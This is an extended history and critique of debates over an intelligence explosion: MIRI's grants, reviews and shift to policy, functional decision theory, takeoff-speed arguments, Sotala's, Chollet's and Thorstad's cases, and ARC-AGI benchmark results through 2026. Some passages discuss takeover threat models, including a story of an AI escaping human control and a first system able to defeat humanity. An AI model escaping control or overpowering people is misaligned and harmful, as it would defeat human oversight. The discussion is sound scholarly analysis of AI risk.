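Open Philanthropy concluded that the reviewed work was about what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. It decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, and gave $500,000 instead. It was unsure of its judgement, wanted a wider variety of approaches to AI safety, and credited MIRI with describing the problem of AI values early and in detail. It also thought MIRI's manner had made some AI researchers more dismissive of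 the problem. MIRI (2016) announced the award as its largest grant to date.

### MIRI's replies

Before seeing the reviews, Soares recorded a 20 per cent chance that *Inductive Coherence* would get a good outside review, 8 per cent for the paper on delays and 10 per cent for the theorem-proving paper. The theorem-proving paper did better than he expected. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result on delays incorrect, but one reviewer found that the paper's proofs did not establish it. MIRI then published clarifications.

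Soares agreed that neither paper on logical uncertainty was compelling alone. One showed how to respect logical relations between statements, and the other how to learn from patterns, such as the frequencies of digits. The simplest methods for the two tasks did not fit together, and the attempt to combine them led to a more general method, "logical induction". In 2017 a machine-learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy considered outstanding reviewed that work very favourably. The review was the main reason for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical after weighing its advisers' views. By July 2022 its grants to MIRI totalled more than $14.7 million, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

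Yudkowsky had warned before the reviews that usable safety ideas would probably have a very simple core, which reviewers would think they could have found themselves. If so, a low estimate of a paper's difficulty is weak evidence about its value. This does not answer the advisers' doubts about relevance. They strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Soares accepted that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, but he thought it would be very hard to make advanced systems safe without a principled understanding of their reasoning. He also thought that basic research might change which kind of AI came first.

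Ten years later, the leading systems are deep neural networks that nobody fully understands, so MIRI's research did not lead to well-understood systems being built first. Soares's other claim is still unresolved, because developers have no proven way to make a superintelligence safe, whether or not they understand how it works.

### A referee's report on decision theory

The agenda also included decision theory, because an AI may have to deal with copies of itself or with agents that can predict its behaviour. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed that an agent should choose as if setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere the procedure runs.

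Suppose a prisoner and her clone must each decide whether to confess. Each gets one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. Causal decision theory, the most popular view among philosophers, recommends confessing, because confessing shortens a prisoner's sentence whatever her clone does. If both reason this way, each gets five years. Functional decision theory treats their choices as the output of one procedure and recommends silence, so each gets one year.

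The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed the paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. The editors rejected it because the authors had already revised it once. Schwarz then took the unusual step of publishing his criticisms, in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagined a person who can avoid ruin by making a single payment of one dollar to a blackmailer. Under the theory, the person should not pay, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz called this insane, since the person is already being blackmailed and cannot choose not to be.

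He recommended against publication because of faults in the paper, not because he disagreed with it. His most serious complaint was that applying the theory requires working out what would happen if a mathematical function gave an output other than its actual one, and the paper does not explain how to do this. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false statement, so the question has no useful answer without a new method. He also found that the paper ignored similar proposals by David Gauthier and Justin Fisher. Muehlhauser had criticised Yudkowsky's work on values in 2011 for ignoring related work in the same way.

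A defender on LessWrong answered the blackmail example by arguing that the person deciding might exist only in the blackmailer's prediction, in which case refusing prevents the blackmail. Schwarz saw the point but thought it irrelevant to what a person who really is being blackmailed should do. MIRI's most effective reply was a better paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), which defended the theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the field's leading journals. Benjamin Levinstein was an academic philosopher, so Soares had in effect followed Muehlhauser's old advice to find an established co-author. In 2019, before the journal accepted the paper, the philosopher William MacAskill had written in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that many people in the rationalist community took the theory very seriously, but academic decision theorists did not.

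### Who continued the work on takeoff

Katja Grace, who had written MIRI's 2013 study of algorithms, continued the empirical work at AI Impacts. MIRI passed on funding to the group, including a $100,000 grant over two years from Open Philanthropy. In 2020 AI Impacts reported on sudden jumps in the history of technology. It found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at the previous rate on at least one measure. The atomic bomb did this for explosive power per kilogram. Large jumps are therefore possible, but the count of ten does not show how common they are, because the researchers had looked for likely examples.

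Paul Christiano changed the terms of the debate in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* by measuring takeoff by the growth of the world economy. Bostrom had measured it by the time one system needs to go from human level to superintelligence. Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would bring the fastest growth in history.

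He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving itself, someone will build one that is slightly worse at it. Even that system would be very valuable, so companies would already be using it widely, and the later one would enter a world that had changed greatly. This argument developed Hanson's 2008 objection to a local takeoff, but without Hanson's assumption that emulations would come first. It also made the dispute easier to test, since output is easier to measure than a machine's intelligence. Neither kind of doubling has happened so far.

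Yudkowsky and Christiano debated AI takeoff online in 2021 and agreed on one test of their views. Christiano gave AI a chance of about 8 per cent of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky at least 16 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by about 2 to 1, and Muehlhauser had thought an update of that size might take ten theses. Progress in mathematics was faster than Christiano expected, but this is weak evidence about what happens once AI passes the human level in most fields.

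### Secrecy, then a public campaign

In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its new results private by default, because ideas for building understandable AI might also help others build dangerous AI. MIRI thereby gave up the academic attention it had cited in 2013 as a reason for doing mathematics. It still had funding, including a two-year grant of $2,652,500 from Open Philanthropy in 2019. In December 2020 MIRI said that the new research had largely failed. Outsiders had seen too little of the research to judge whether the ideas or the work on them had been at fault.

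In a *Time* article in March 2023, Yudkowsky called for governments to shut down the training of the most powerful AI systems. MIRI's 2024 strategy ranked policy first, public communication second and research third. In the comments on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, one reader welcomed the change but wondered whether staff recruited for technical work would have the skills for it. MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team the same year.

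Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. It became a bestseller and won praise from some academics, including the economist Ben Bernanke. The book includes a story in which an AI escapes human control and becomes superintelligent, but its main argument is that developers have only one chance, because they can test their safety methods only on AI too weak to take over, and the methods then have to work the first time on AI that is strong enough.

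MacAskill objected that this depends on a sudden, large jump in ability, which the book does not do enough to defend. If AI improved gradually, researchers could learn from many systems, each only slightly weaker than the next. The editor Clara Collier made a similar criticism in the magazine *Asterisk*. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the argument does not need an intelligence explosion, because at any speed there is a first system that could defeat humanity. This is true, but speed affects how much that system differs from those already tested, and so how likely the old methods are to fail. The institute had stopped working on takeoff because the evidence was so hard to get, and twelve years later critics of its best-known book were still asking for that evidence.

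MIRI went into 2026 mainly as a policy and communications organisation, campaigning for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence.

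## Two arguments from cognitive science in 2017

In 2017, two writers outside MIRI used research on human minds to reach opposite conclusions about how far and how fast machines could surpass people. Kaj Sotala, who had summarised the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate for the institute, thought AI could become far better than human experts, possibly in a short time. François Chollet, a Google engineer who had created the deep-learning library Keras, thought an intelligence explosion would not happen.

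### How experts make decisions

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala answered critics who argued that the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, for example, forecasting 20 days further ahead requires measurements about 1,000 times as accurate. Sotala accepted that such limits exist but saw no reason to think that humans were already close to them. The paper appeared in *Physica Scripta*, the physics journal that had published his 2015 survey.

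Sotala treated intelligence as the ability to learn, from few observations, which actions best serve one's goals, so he could draw on research into how people become experts. The psychologist Gary Klein had found that novices reason through their options, while experts usually recognise a familiar situation and know at once what to do. In one of Klein's cases, firefighters were spraying water on a kitchen fire when their lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered them out. The floor then collapsed into a basement fire he hadn't known about. The room had been too hot and too quiet for an ordinary kitchen fire. Psychologists use the term "mental representations" for stored patterns like the lieutenant's.

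In an unfamiliar situation, an expert uses these patterns to simulate what might happen. Klein described a professor who predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism, using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. People's simulations usually have at most about three causes and six steps, and Klein suspected that working memory sets the limit.

Practice improves these representations only if people find out how well they are doing. In 1992 James Shanteau listed weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants among the experts who perform well, and clinical psychologists, court judges and stockbrokers among those who perform badly. Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who came from opposing schools of research on expert intuition, agreed in 2009 that such intuition is reliable only when clear signs regularly precede the same outcomes and people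 learn quickly whether they were right. They thought that long-term political forecasting offered almost no such signs.

Some people nevertheless forecast politics well over shorter periods. Philip Tetlock ran a contest in which participants gave probabilities for events such as a North Korean missile launch. If a forecaster gives probability *p* to what happens, the score is 2(1 − *p*)², so lower is better and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.5. In the first year, the best participants, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.07, the score of someone who always gives about 81 per cent to the right answer. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away, although they had no special knowledge of most of the subjects.

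### From experts to machines

Sotala argued that a machine could improve on both parts of expertise. With more working memory, it could run simulations with far more causes, follow several lines of enquiry at once and correct its model when a prediction failed. It could also find patterns that people miss. Using only Facebook "likes", programs already judged people's personalities slightly better than their friends did.

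He thought that modest improvements might bring large gains. Some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on many questions, so he inferred that they could not have considered vastly more factors than everyone else. Yet they could see about three times as far ahead. His inference is shaky because nobody had counted the factors. Teamwork also helped, lowering scores by 0.02 to 0.10.

Sotala cited a 50-year study of more than 5,000 exceptionally talented young people as evidence that greater intelligence still brings benefits at the top of the human range.

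| Group | Earned a doctorate | Tenure at a top-50 US university | Earned a patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 1% | No figure | 1% |
| Bottom quarter of the top 1% | 20% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Top quarter of the top 1% | 32% | 3% | 7.5% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | No figure | No figure | 19% |

He added that human brains are limited by factors unrelated to the value of intelligence, such as the width of the birth canal and the energy that brain tissue uses. It would be a coincidence if returns to intelligence began to diminish sharply at exactly the level these limits allow. The table suggests that ability still matters near the top, but it can't measure how much, because a slight advantage can decide who gets something scarce, such as a tenured post.

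A machine might also learn slowly because it needs to interact with the world. Sotala replied that chess players spend more time studying published games than playing. They guess a grandmaster's next move, then check their guess. An AI could do the same with recorded conversations and scientific papers. It could master mathematics or software security with little outside help, though physics would probably require new experiments.

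His conclusion depended on what AI would need to get past the human level. If larger simulations and more lines of enquiry were enough, progress could be very fast, but if AI needed new ideas, it could take much longer. The research on experts could not settle this, so he claimed only that rapid development "cannot be ruled out".

Sotala was right that machines could learn a great deal from stored material, since developers train today's models mostly on existing text. He also suggested that AI might reach superhuman mathematics by combining proof-checking programs with a learned sense of which steps are worth trying. AI has since solved famous open problems. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing question about networks. His hope that AI would learn from less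 data than people need has not come true for language models, which train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

### Chollet's case against an explosion

Chollet published his essay online, without peer review. The Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* reprints the essay's opening, which quotes I. J. Good's 1965 argument. Chollet denied that a superhuman machine could go on to build better ones by itself.

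François Chollet began by rejecting the idea of general intelligence. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems, so he concluded that intelligence exists only in relation to particular problems. In his view, human intelligence is specialized for being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He also cited children who grew up in the wild and could not learn language afterwards. Critics in the 2012 symposium had made similar points about bodies and culture.

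Chollet also argued that a person's surroundings limit what their intelligence can achieve. If intelligence alone determined success, people with very high IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world. He noted that they don't, and that the physicist Richard Feynman reported an IQ of only 126. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and a language of fewer than 5,000 words.

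In his view, most human intelligence lies in culture, which includes books, mathematics, computers and science. No individual could build a superhuman AI, but a civilisation might do so over centuries. That AI would be no more able than a single person to build a better one alone. It would contribute to the civilisation that was already improving AI.

Finally, he argued that many systems already improve themselves without explosive growth. Robots help to make better robots, and empires use conquered resources to conquer more, but each eventually meets bottlenecks or resistance. His main example was science, which has far more people and better tools than it used to. Yet he thought physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. He concluded that such systems progress linearly at best, or level off.

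### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage that December in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He tried to show only that Chollet's arguments failed to rule out an explosion, not that one would happen.

The theorem was the easiest to answer, because it treats every possible sequence of events as equally likely, while the real world is full of patterns. Suppose all eight possible sequences of three coin tosses are equally likely. Two of them begin with two heads, and one of those ends in heads and the other in tails, so after two heads no rule can predict the third toss better than chance.

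Yudkowsky used Laplace's rule of succession to show how one method can be more general than another. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule puts the chance of heads on the next toss at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, this is about two thirds. A program that always answers 73 per cent is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time, but Laplace's rule comes close to the right answer for any coin after a few hundred tosses. A person can also notice that a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, where the rule would keep giving heads a chance of about one third. Intelligence can therefore be more or less general even if nothing is good at every conceivable problem, and Chollet's theorem gives no reason to think humans are the most general minds possible.

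Yudkowsky accepted that minds need experience, but asked why they should need much of it. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero had taught itself Go in three days, without studying human games, and far surpassed the best players. He saw no sharp difference between this and learning to reason or do science, but the research that Sotala reviewed suggests that feedback is one. Go gives a learner a clear result after every game, whereas a researcher may wait years to find out whether an idea was good. In 2026, AI agents still did much better on research tasks with easily checked results than on open-ended ones. Chollet's point about experience is therefore still a reason why some abilities may improve slowly.

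His argument from high IQs fails. All humans have nearly the same brain design, so the differences between them are weak evidence about what a very different mind could do. As Yudkowsky put it, the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but that doesn't show that humans can't reach the Moon. Sotala's figures are also evidence against the claim that exceptional ability makes little difference, although they don't show that it would let anyone take over the world.

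On culture, Yudkowsky replied that single programs had already surpassed everything civilisation had learned about chess and Go. He again cited Kasparov's 1999 internet game, which is as weak an example here as it was in his 2013 report. Chollet was right that AI research is currently a collective effort, but this does not show that it must remain one.

Chollet had also written that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI researchers thought 1,000 times as fast but their computers ran no faster. He guessed that progress would be perhaps 50 times as fast, because they would choose smaller experiments. With the same experiments, a fiftyfold speed-up would be possible only if everything except thinking took less than 2 per cent of research time today. Fifty may be too high, but Chollet's claim requires almost no speed-up, which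 is much harder to believe.

The claim about linear progress is false as a general rule, because the world economy has grown roughly exponentially for a long time. But Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent science had progressed at a steady rate. He blamed human bureaucracies for this, as he had in 2013, and again offered little evidence. This steady rate is the most serious problem the essay raises for an intelligence explosion, because it suggests that discoveries get harder to make.

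### Other cognitive scientists

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that people gain knowledge by forming explanations and testing them against reality, and that running an algorithm faster does not remove the need for this. Like Chollet's argument, this is a good reason to expect delays, but it does not show how long they would be. Pinker also thought that people who fear superintelligence confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. That criticism does not address the argument from instrumental convergence, which assumes no such desire.

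Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had spoken at the 2009 Singularity Summit, took the danger more seriously. In a 2013 *New Yorker* article, he wrote that he expected machines to surpass people at almost everything before the end of the century. He doubted the methods researchers were using. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he argued that neural networks needed too much data and performed badly in situations unlike those in their training. In September 2025 he wrote in *The New York Times* that making language models larger would not produce general intelligence, and that developers should use ideas from cognitive science, such as explicit models of the world.

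Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who had been Hofstadter's doctoral student, examined why people keep predicting human-level AI too early. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she described four fallacies:

- Treating success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence.
- Assuming that what is easy for people is easy for machines, and that what is hard for people is hard for machines.
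- Describing programs with words such as "understand" and "learn", which suggest human abilities they may lack.
- Supposing that intelligence is all in the brain and does not depend on the body, emotions or culture.

The warning about narrow tasks has held up least well. Training networks to predict text, which looked like a narrow task, led to systems that can write, program and do mathematics. The fallacies she describes are also errors in reasoning, so a forecast that contains one may still be correct.

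### Chollet's benchmark

In 2019 Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, and released a set of puzzles, later known as ARC-AGI-1, to test this. Each puzzle shows a few examples of how one coloured grid turns into another, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. In January 2025, soon after an OpenAI model did well on the test, Chollet said that passing it showed "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to handle unfamiliar problems, but revealed little about how close a system was to human intelligence. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the remark on his blog.

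Mitchell and her colleagues found a related problem that October in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger and colleagues 2025). On puzzles like Chollet's, some models gave as many correct answers as people when they received the grids as text. But when asked to explain their answers, the models gave rules based on superficial features of the grids more often than people did. Counting correct answers could therefore exaggerate how well the models understood the puzzles.

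Chollet's foundation released a harder test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It puts an AI into small games without telling it the rules or the goal. People solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The score for each level compares the AI with the second best of ten people playing for the first time. It is the person's number of actions divided by the AI's, squared, with a maximum of 1. An AI that takes ten times as many actions as the person scores 1 per cent, and one that takes 26 per cent more scores about 63 per cent.

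| Month in 2026 | Model | Official setup | Setup with the developer's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | No figure |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | No figure |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | No figure | 100% |

The July scores come from two articles in The Decoder, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September result in the official setup, and EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) gives the higher one. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports the first perfect score.

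In July OpenAI used two settings that preserved the model's reasoning between steps and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. Chollet accepted general settings like these if every customer could use them, but ruled out software written for the benchmark. He had good reason to exclude such software, since in one test Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with hand-made software, and zero on an unfamiliar game. OpenAI's settings, by contrast, fit Chollet's 2017 view that much of intelligence lies outside the brain, because the same model solved more puzzles when it had better access to its own notes.

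Small teams also made rapid progress. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best competition entry on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles scored 91.25 per cent, up from 24.03 per cent a year earlier.

Some of the improvement may come from practice on similar puzzles. Opus 5 gained much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. When one of the games combined rules in an unusual way, Opus 5 did worse than an earlier Claude model. Even so, general-purpose models went from almost complete failure to matching capable first-time players in about eight months. That is hard to reconcile with Chollet's early claim that intelligence is always highly specialised. The results are weaker evidence against his claim about linear progress, because a score that stops at 100 per cent cannot show whether the underlying ability is still speeding up.

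## David Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Chalmers's commentators had said little in 2012 about his proportionality thesis, the assumption that a more intelligent machine is a proportionately better designer. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, examined assumptions of this kind in "Against the singularity hypothesis", which *Philosophical Studies* published online in May 2024. Earlier academic critics had mostly doubted that general intelligence was a coherent idea, or that machines would soon reach the human level. Thorstad set both doubts aside for the sake of argument and asked whether machines would then improve fast enough, and for long enough, to far surpass humans.

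Thorstad wrote the paper while working at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, in a job paid for mainly by effective altruists. He said in an interview recorded in October 2025, Jacob Haimes's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, that people kept asking him to respond to forum posts and chats about AI risk, and that he preferred to answer arguments in refereed journals. He chose the singularity hypothesis because Chalmers and Bostrom had defended it in enough detail to answer. He called its growth assumptions "implausible" in the abstract of a 2022 working paper and "undersupported" in the published abstract. "Undersupported" fits his argument better, because he mainly shows gaps in the case for an intelligence explosion.

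### What the hypothesis requires

Thorstad took his definition from the editors of the 2012 Springer volume. It has three parts:

1. A quantity, which here is the general intelligence of AI systems that improve themselves.
2. Accelerating growth in that quantity.
3. A discontinuity in human history, after which humanity's fate depends largely on those systems.

The second part is more demanding than it sounds. If intelligence grew by 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold rise would take almost 350 years. If it doubled every two years, the same rise would still take 20 years. Most advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising and intelligence reaches infinity at a fixed date. In Bostrom's example, a thousandfold rise takes less than 18 months.

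For the singularity hypothesis to hold, the growth also has to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. In late 2026, it is about 8.3 billion.

A commenter on Nicholas Kruus's *Summary* of the paper asked why an explosion would need to be "sustained", since a few days of it might be enough. Thorstad answered that a short burst would end like population growth, impressive but not a break in history. The commenter replied that the break comes when humans are no longer the most intelligent agents and no longer control their future. The disagreement matters because Thorstad's evidence is strongest against growth over many orders of magnitude, and much weaker against a rise just large enough for machines to outmanoeuvre people.

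### The burden of proof

Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low probability before anyone looks at the evidence for it.

Another commenter on Kruus's post argued that the claim was not extraordinary, because economic growth has accelerated over the very long run. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) describes the best-known evidence, the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 finding that growth rates had risen roughly in proportion to population over the past million years. Thorstad rejected this reading of history in the comments on Riley Harris's *Summary* (2024), a later digest of his paper. He said that the fastest sustained growth anyone had seen was exponential, which has a constant percentage rate. Ryan Greenblatt replied that a series of shifts from slower to faster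 growth sounds very much like acceleration.

Greenblatt is right that growth has accelerated over the long run, so the starting probability of the singularity hypothesis should be higher than Thorstad suggests. But world growth has not accelerated since the 1960s. In models like Kremer's, more people produce more ideas, and those ideas allow the world to support more people. That loop broke when families began having fewer children as they grew richer. AI systems might restore it, since a growing economy can buy more of them, but history cannot show that they will.

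A third commenter asked Thorstad what evidence, short of an intelligence explosion, would persuade him. In his article, Thorstad asks for "many excellent reasons" but does not describe a measurement that would count as one.

### Ideas that get harder to find

His second reason is that discoveries get harder to make. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish that are easiest to catch go first. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies put far more money and people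 into the work. Thorstad accepts that machines could handle large amounts of existing knowledge better than people can, but he argues that this would not help much because the problems themselves become harder.

The most important reply is that a self-improving AI would also increase the amount of research. Ord sets out the model that economists usually adapt for this purpose. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *L* the amount of research labour. Then

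d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1 − *β*).

Here *δ* is a constant for researchers' productivity. If *λ* is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because they duplicate one another's work. A larger *β* means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers *C*, then *L* = *CA*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many researchers. Substituting this gives

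d*A*/d*t* = *δC*^*λ* *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*).

Growth is hyperbolic if the exponent is above 1, which happens when *λ* is greater than *β*. If *λ* is 0.7 and *β* is 0.5, for example, the exponent is 1.2, so growth explodes even though every discovery is harder than the last. If *λ* stays at 0.7 and *β* is 0.9, the exponent is 0.8, and growth is slower than exponential.

Thorstad's own semiconductor figures point to explosive growth. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it rose about 3 million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the research needed for each doubling rose only eighteen-fold. Each doubling therefore took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. Suppose chips had done all this research themselves, and that twice the transistors meant twice the research. The first doubling would have taken two years, the next about 14 months and the one after that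 about 8 months. The falling productivity of research would not have prevented this explosion by itself, but bottlenecks would have, because companies also had to build factories and test equipment.

Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI made the general point in the comments on Harris's digest. Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns decisive, only one of five reasons for doubt, and that he wanted to see an argument strong enough to overcome all five. He was less careful on his blog, where he wrote that if each doubling is harder than the last, "the pace of doubling will steadily slow", even when AI does all the research. One of Kruus's commenters pointed out that this does not follow, and that the paper does not contain the mistake.

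Sevilla also argued that standard growth models predict hyperbolic growth if AI can replace most workers. Thorstad replied that this was a separate, economic question that belonged in economics journals. This was a poor answer because his own evidence on research productivity comes from the same branch of economics. The evidence is less favourable to an explosion for AI software than for chips, and the software estimates Eth and Davidson collected fall on both sides of the threshold for an explosion.

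### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad's third reason is that one slow step can hold up a whole process. If nine tenths of a program's running time is eliminated and the rest stays the same, the program becomes only ten times as fast. He expects some steps in AI research to be hard to speed up, such as mining materials, building factories and generating power. He also suggests that computer scientists may already be close to the best possible methods for basic tasks such as search, because they have worked on them for so long.

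Thorstad concludes that a single bottleneck could "halt an intelligence explosion", but his arithmetic shows only that it would limit the explosion's speed. Research that ran ten times as fast would still bring a decade of progress every year, which Ord considers dangerous enough. A commenter on Harris's digest added that the ingredients of AI progress can partly replace one another. If data is scarce, developers can look for algorithms that need less of it or use computing power to generate more. This is a good answer for data, but better algorithms can make up for a lack of chip factories only for a short time.

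A later result has weakened the suggestion about search. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published AI-found refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which showed that 3-SAT, a search problem that computer scientists had studied for decades, can be solved faster than the hypothesis allowed. The faster method may not be useful in practice, but the result shows that long study is weak evidence that a method is close to the best possible.

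The fourth reason is that growth eventually meets physical limits. Packing more transistors onto a chip makes it hotter, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistor parts are only about ten atoms wide. A commenter on Kruus's post doubted that energy costs had risen faster than computing power. Thorstad cited research on heat and a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that advanced AI would require a breakthrough in energy. The commenter's doubt was reasonable, since the energy needed for each calculation has kept falling even as chips and data centres use more in total.

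Developers have so far overcome the limits of single chips by buying many more of them. This supports Thorstad's view that progress depends on ever larger investment, but it does not show how far progress can go. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks, available training data and intelligence itself. An intelligence explosion could stop at the lowest of these, far below the most intelligent machine that physics allows, and still end far above the human level.

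### Whether performance keeps up with hardware

Thorstad's fifth reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

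This is a strong objection to inferring rising intelligence directly from a hardware chart, but it has two weaknesses as an objection to an intelligence explosion. First, it depends on the choice of scale, which already made the chess figures in Yudkowsky's report ambiguous. Ord argues that overall measures of AI progress have the same problem, because nobody has shown which scale is the natural one. Second, more computing power can also run more copies of an AI. With 33 million times the hardware, a company could run 33 million times as many AI researchers of the same intelligence, and the growth model above requires only more research labour.

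Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that had grown exponentially. METR has since provided one, the "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. On routine professional computer tasks, the time horizon has grown exponentially in recent years, and perhaps faster. But Ord warns that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that a model never failed at the kinds of task in the test. The model might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and a different AI might be able to do much harder work.

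### The arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad then asked whether the two leading philosophical defences were strong enough to outweigh these reasons. He found only one piece of evidence for the proportionality thesis in Chalmers's article, the comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He called this the observational argument and made two objections to it.

One problem with Chalmers's example from early computing is that it covers a single moment, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Returns can be high at the start, but his argument requires them to stay high for dozens of generations of machines.

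Thorstad's other objection is that Chalmers moved from intelligence to the ability to design things. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design a computer. Chalmers could reply with the version of his argument that replaces intelligence with design ability. Thorstad argues that the example then fails because Turing's machines could not design anything, and the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person may have been very large. Both objections succeed. They leave the proportionality thesis without support but do not show that it is false.

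Bostrom had offered five reasons why recalcitrance, a system's resistance to improvement, might be low. Thorstad found three of them plausible but too weak. Engineers could quickly improve the first brain emulation, an AI could read far more text, and its owners could buy more hardware, but he saw no reason to think that any of these gains would continue until the system was superintelligent. He noted that humanity already has the contents of the Library of Congress, and that this knowledge "has only taken us so far". The record of language models since then partly supports his view. Training on enormous amounts of text made them much more capable than most people expected, but no model suddenly became superintelligent as a result.

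The other two reasons were that one software insight might be enough, and that an AI's general reasoning might overtake its specialised skills and begin to drive its progress. Thorstad said both reasons restated the hope of an explosion without giving evidence for it.

Thorstad then challenged the growth figures behind Bostrom's example, in which constant effort doubled a system's capacity every 18 months. He objected that the effort had not been constant and that intelligence had not doubled along with the hardware. The first objection is correct but weakens the example less than he thought, because recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation is the effort needed for one more unit of capacity, not for one more doubling. If capacity means transistors, it rose about 3 million-fold from 1971 to 2014 while effort rose eighteen-fold, so the effort needed per unit fell by a factor of about 165,000. With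 that rate of decline, Bostrom's equation still produces an explosion. Thorstad's case against the example therefore depends on his second objection, that transistors are a bad measure of intelligence.

### "Rebooting the singularity"

The most direct philosophical reply is "Rebooting the Singularity", by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher at Rutgers University–Newark, and Tom Davidson, who had worked with Eth on the software estimates. Kirk-Giannini had already reviewed the main arguments for catastrophic risk with Bales and D'Alessandro in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

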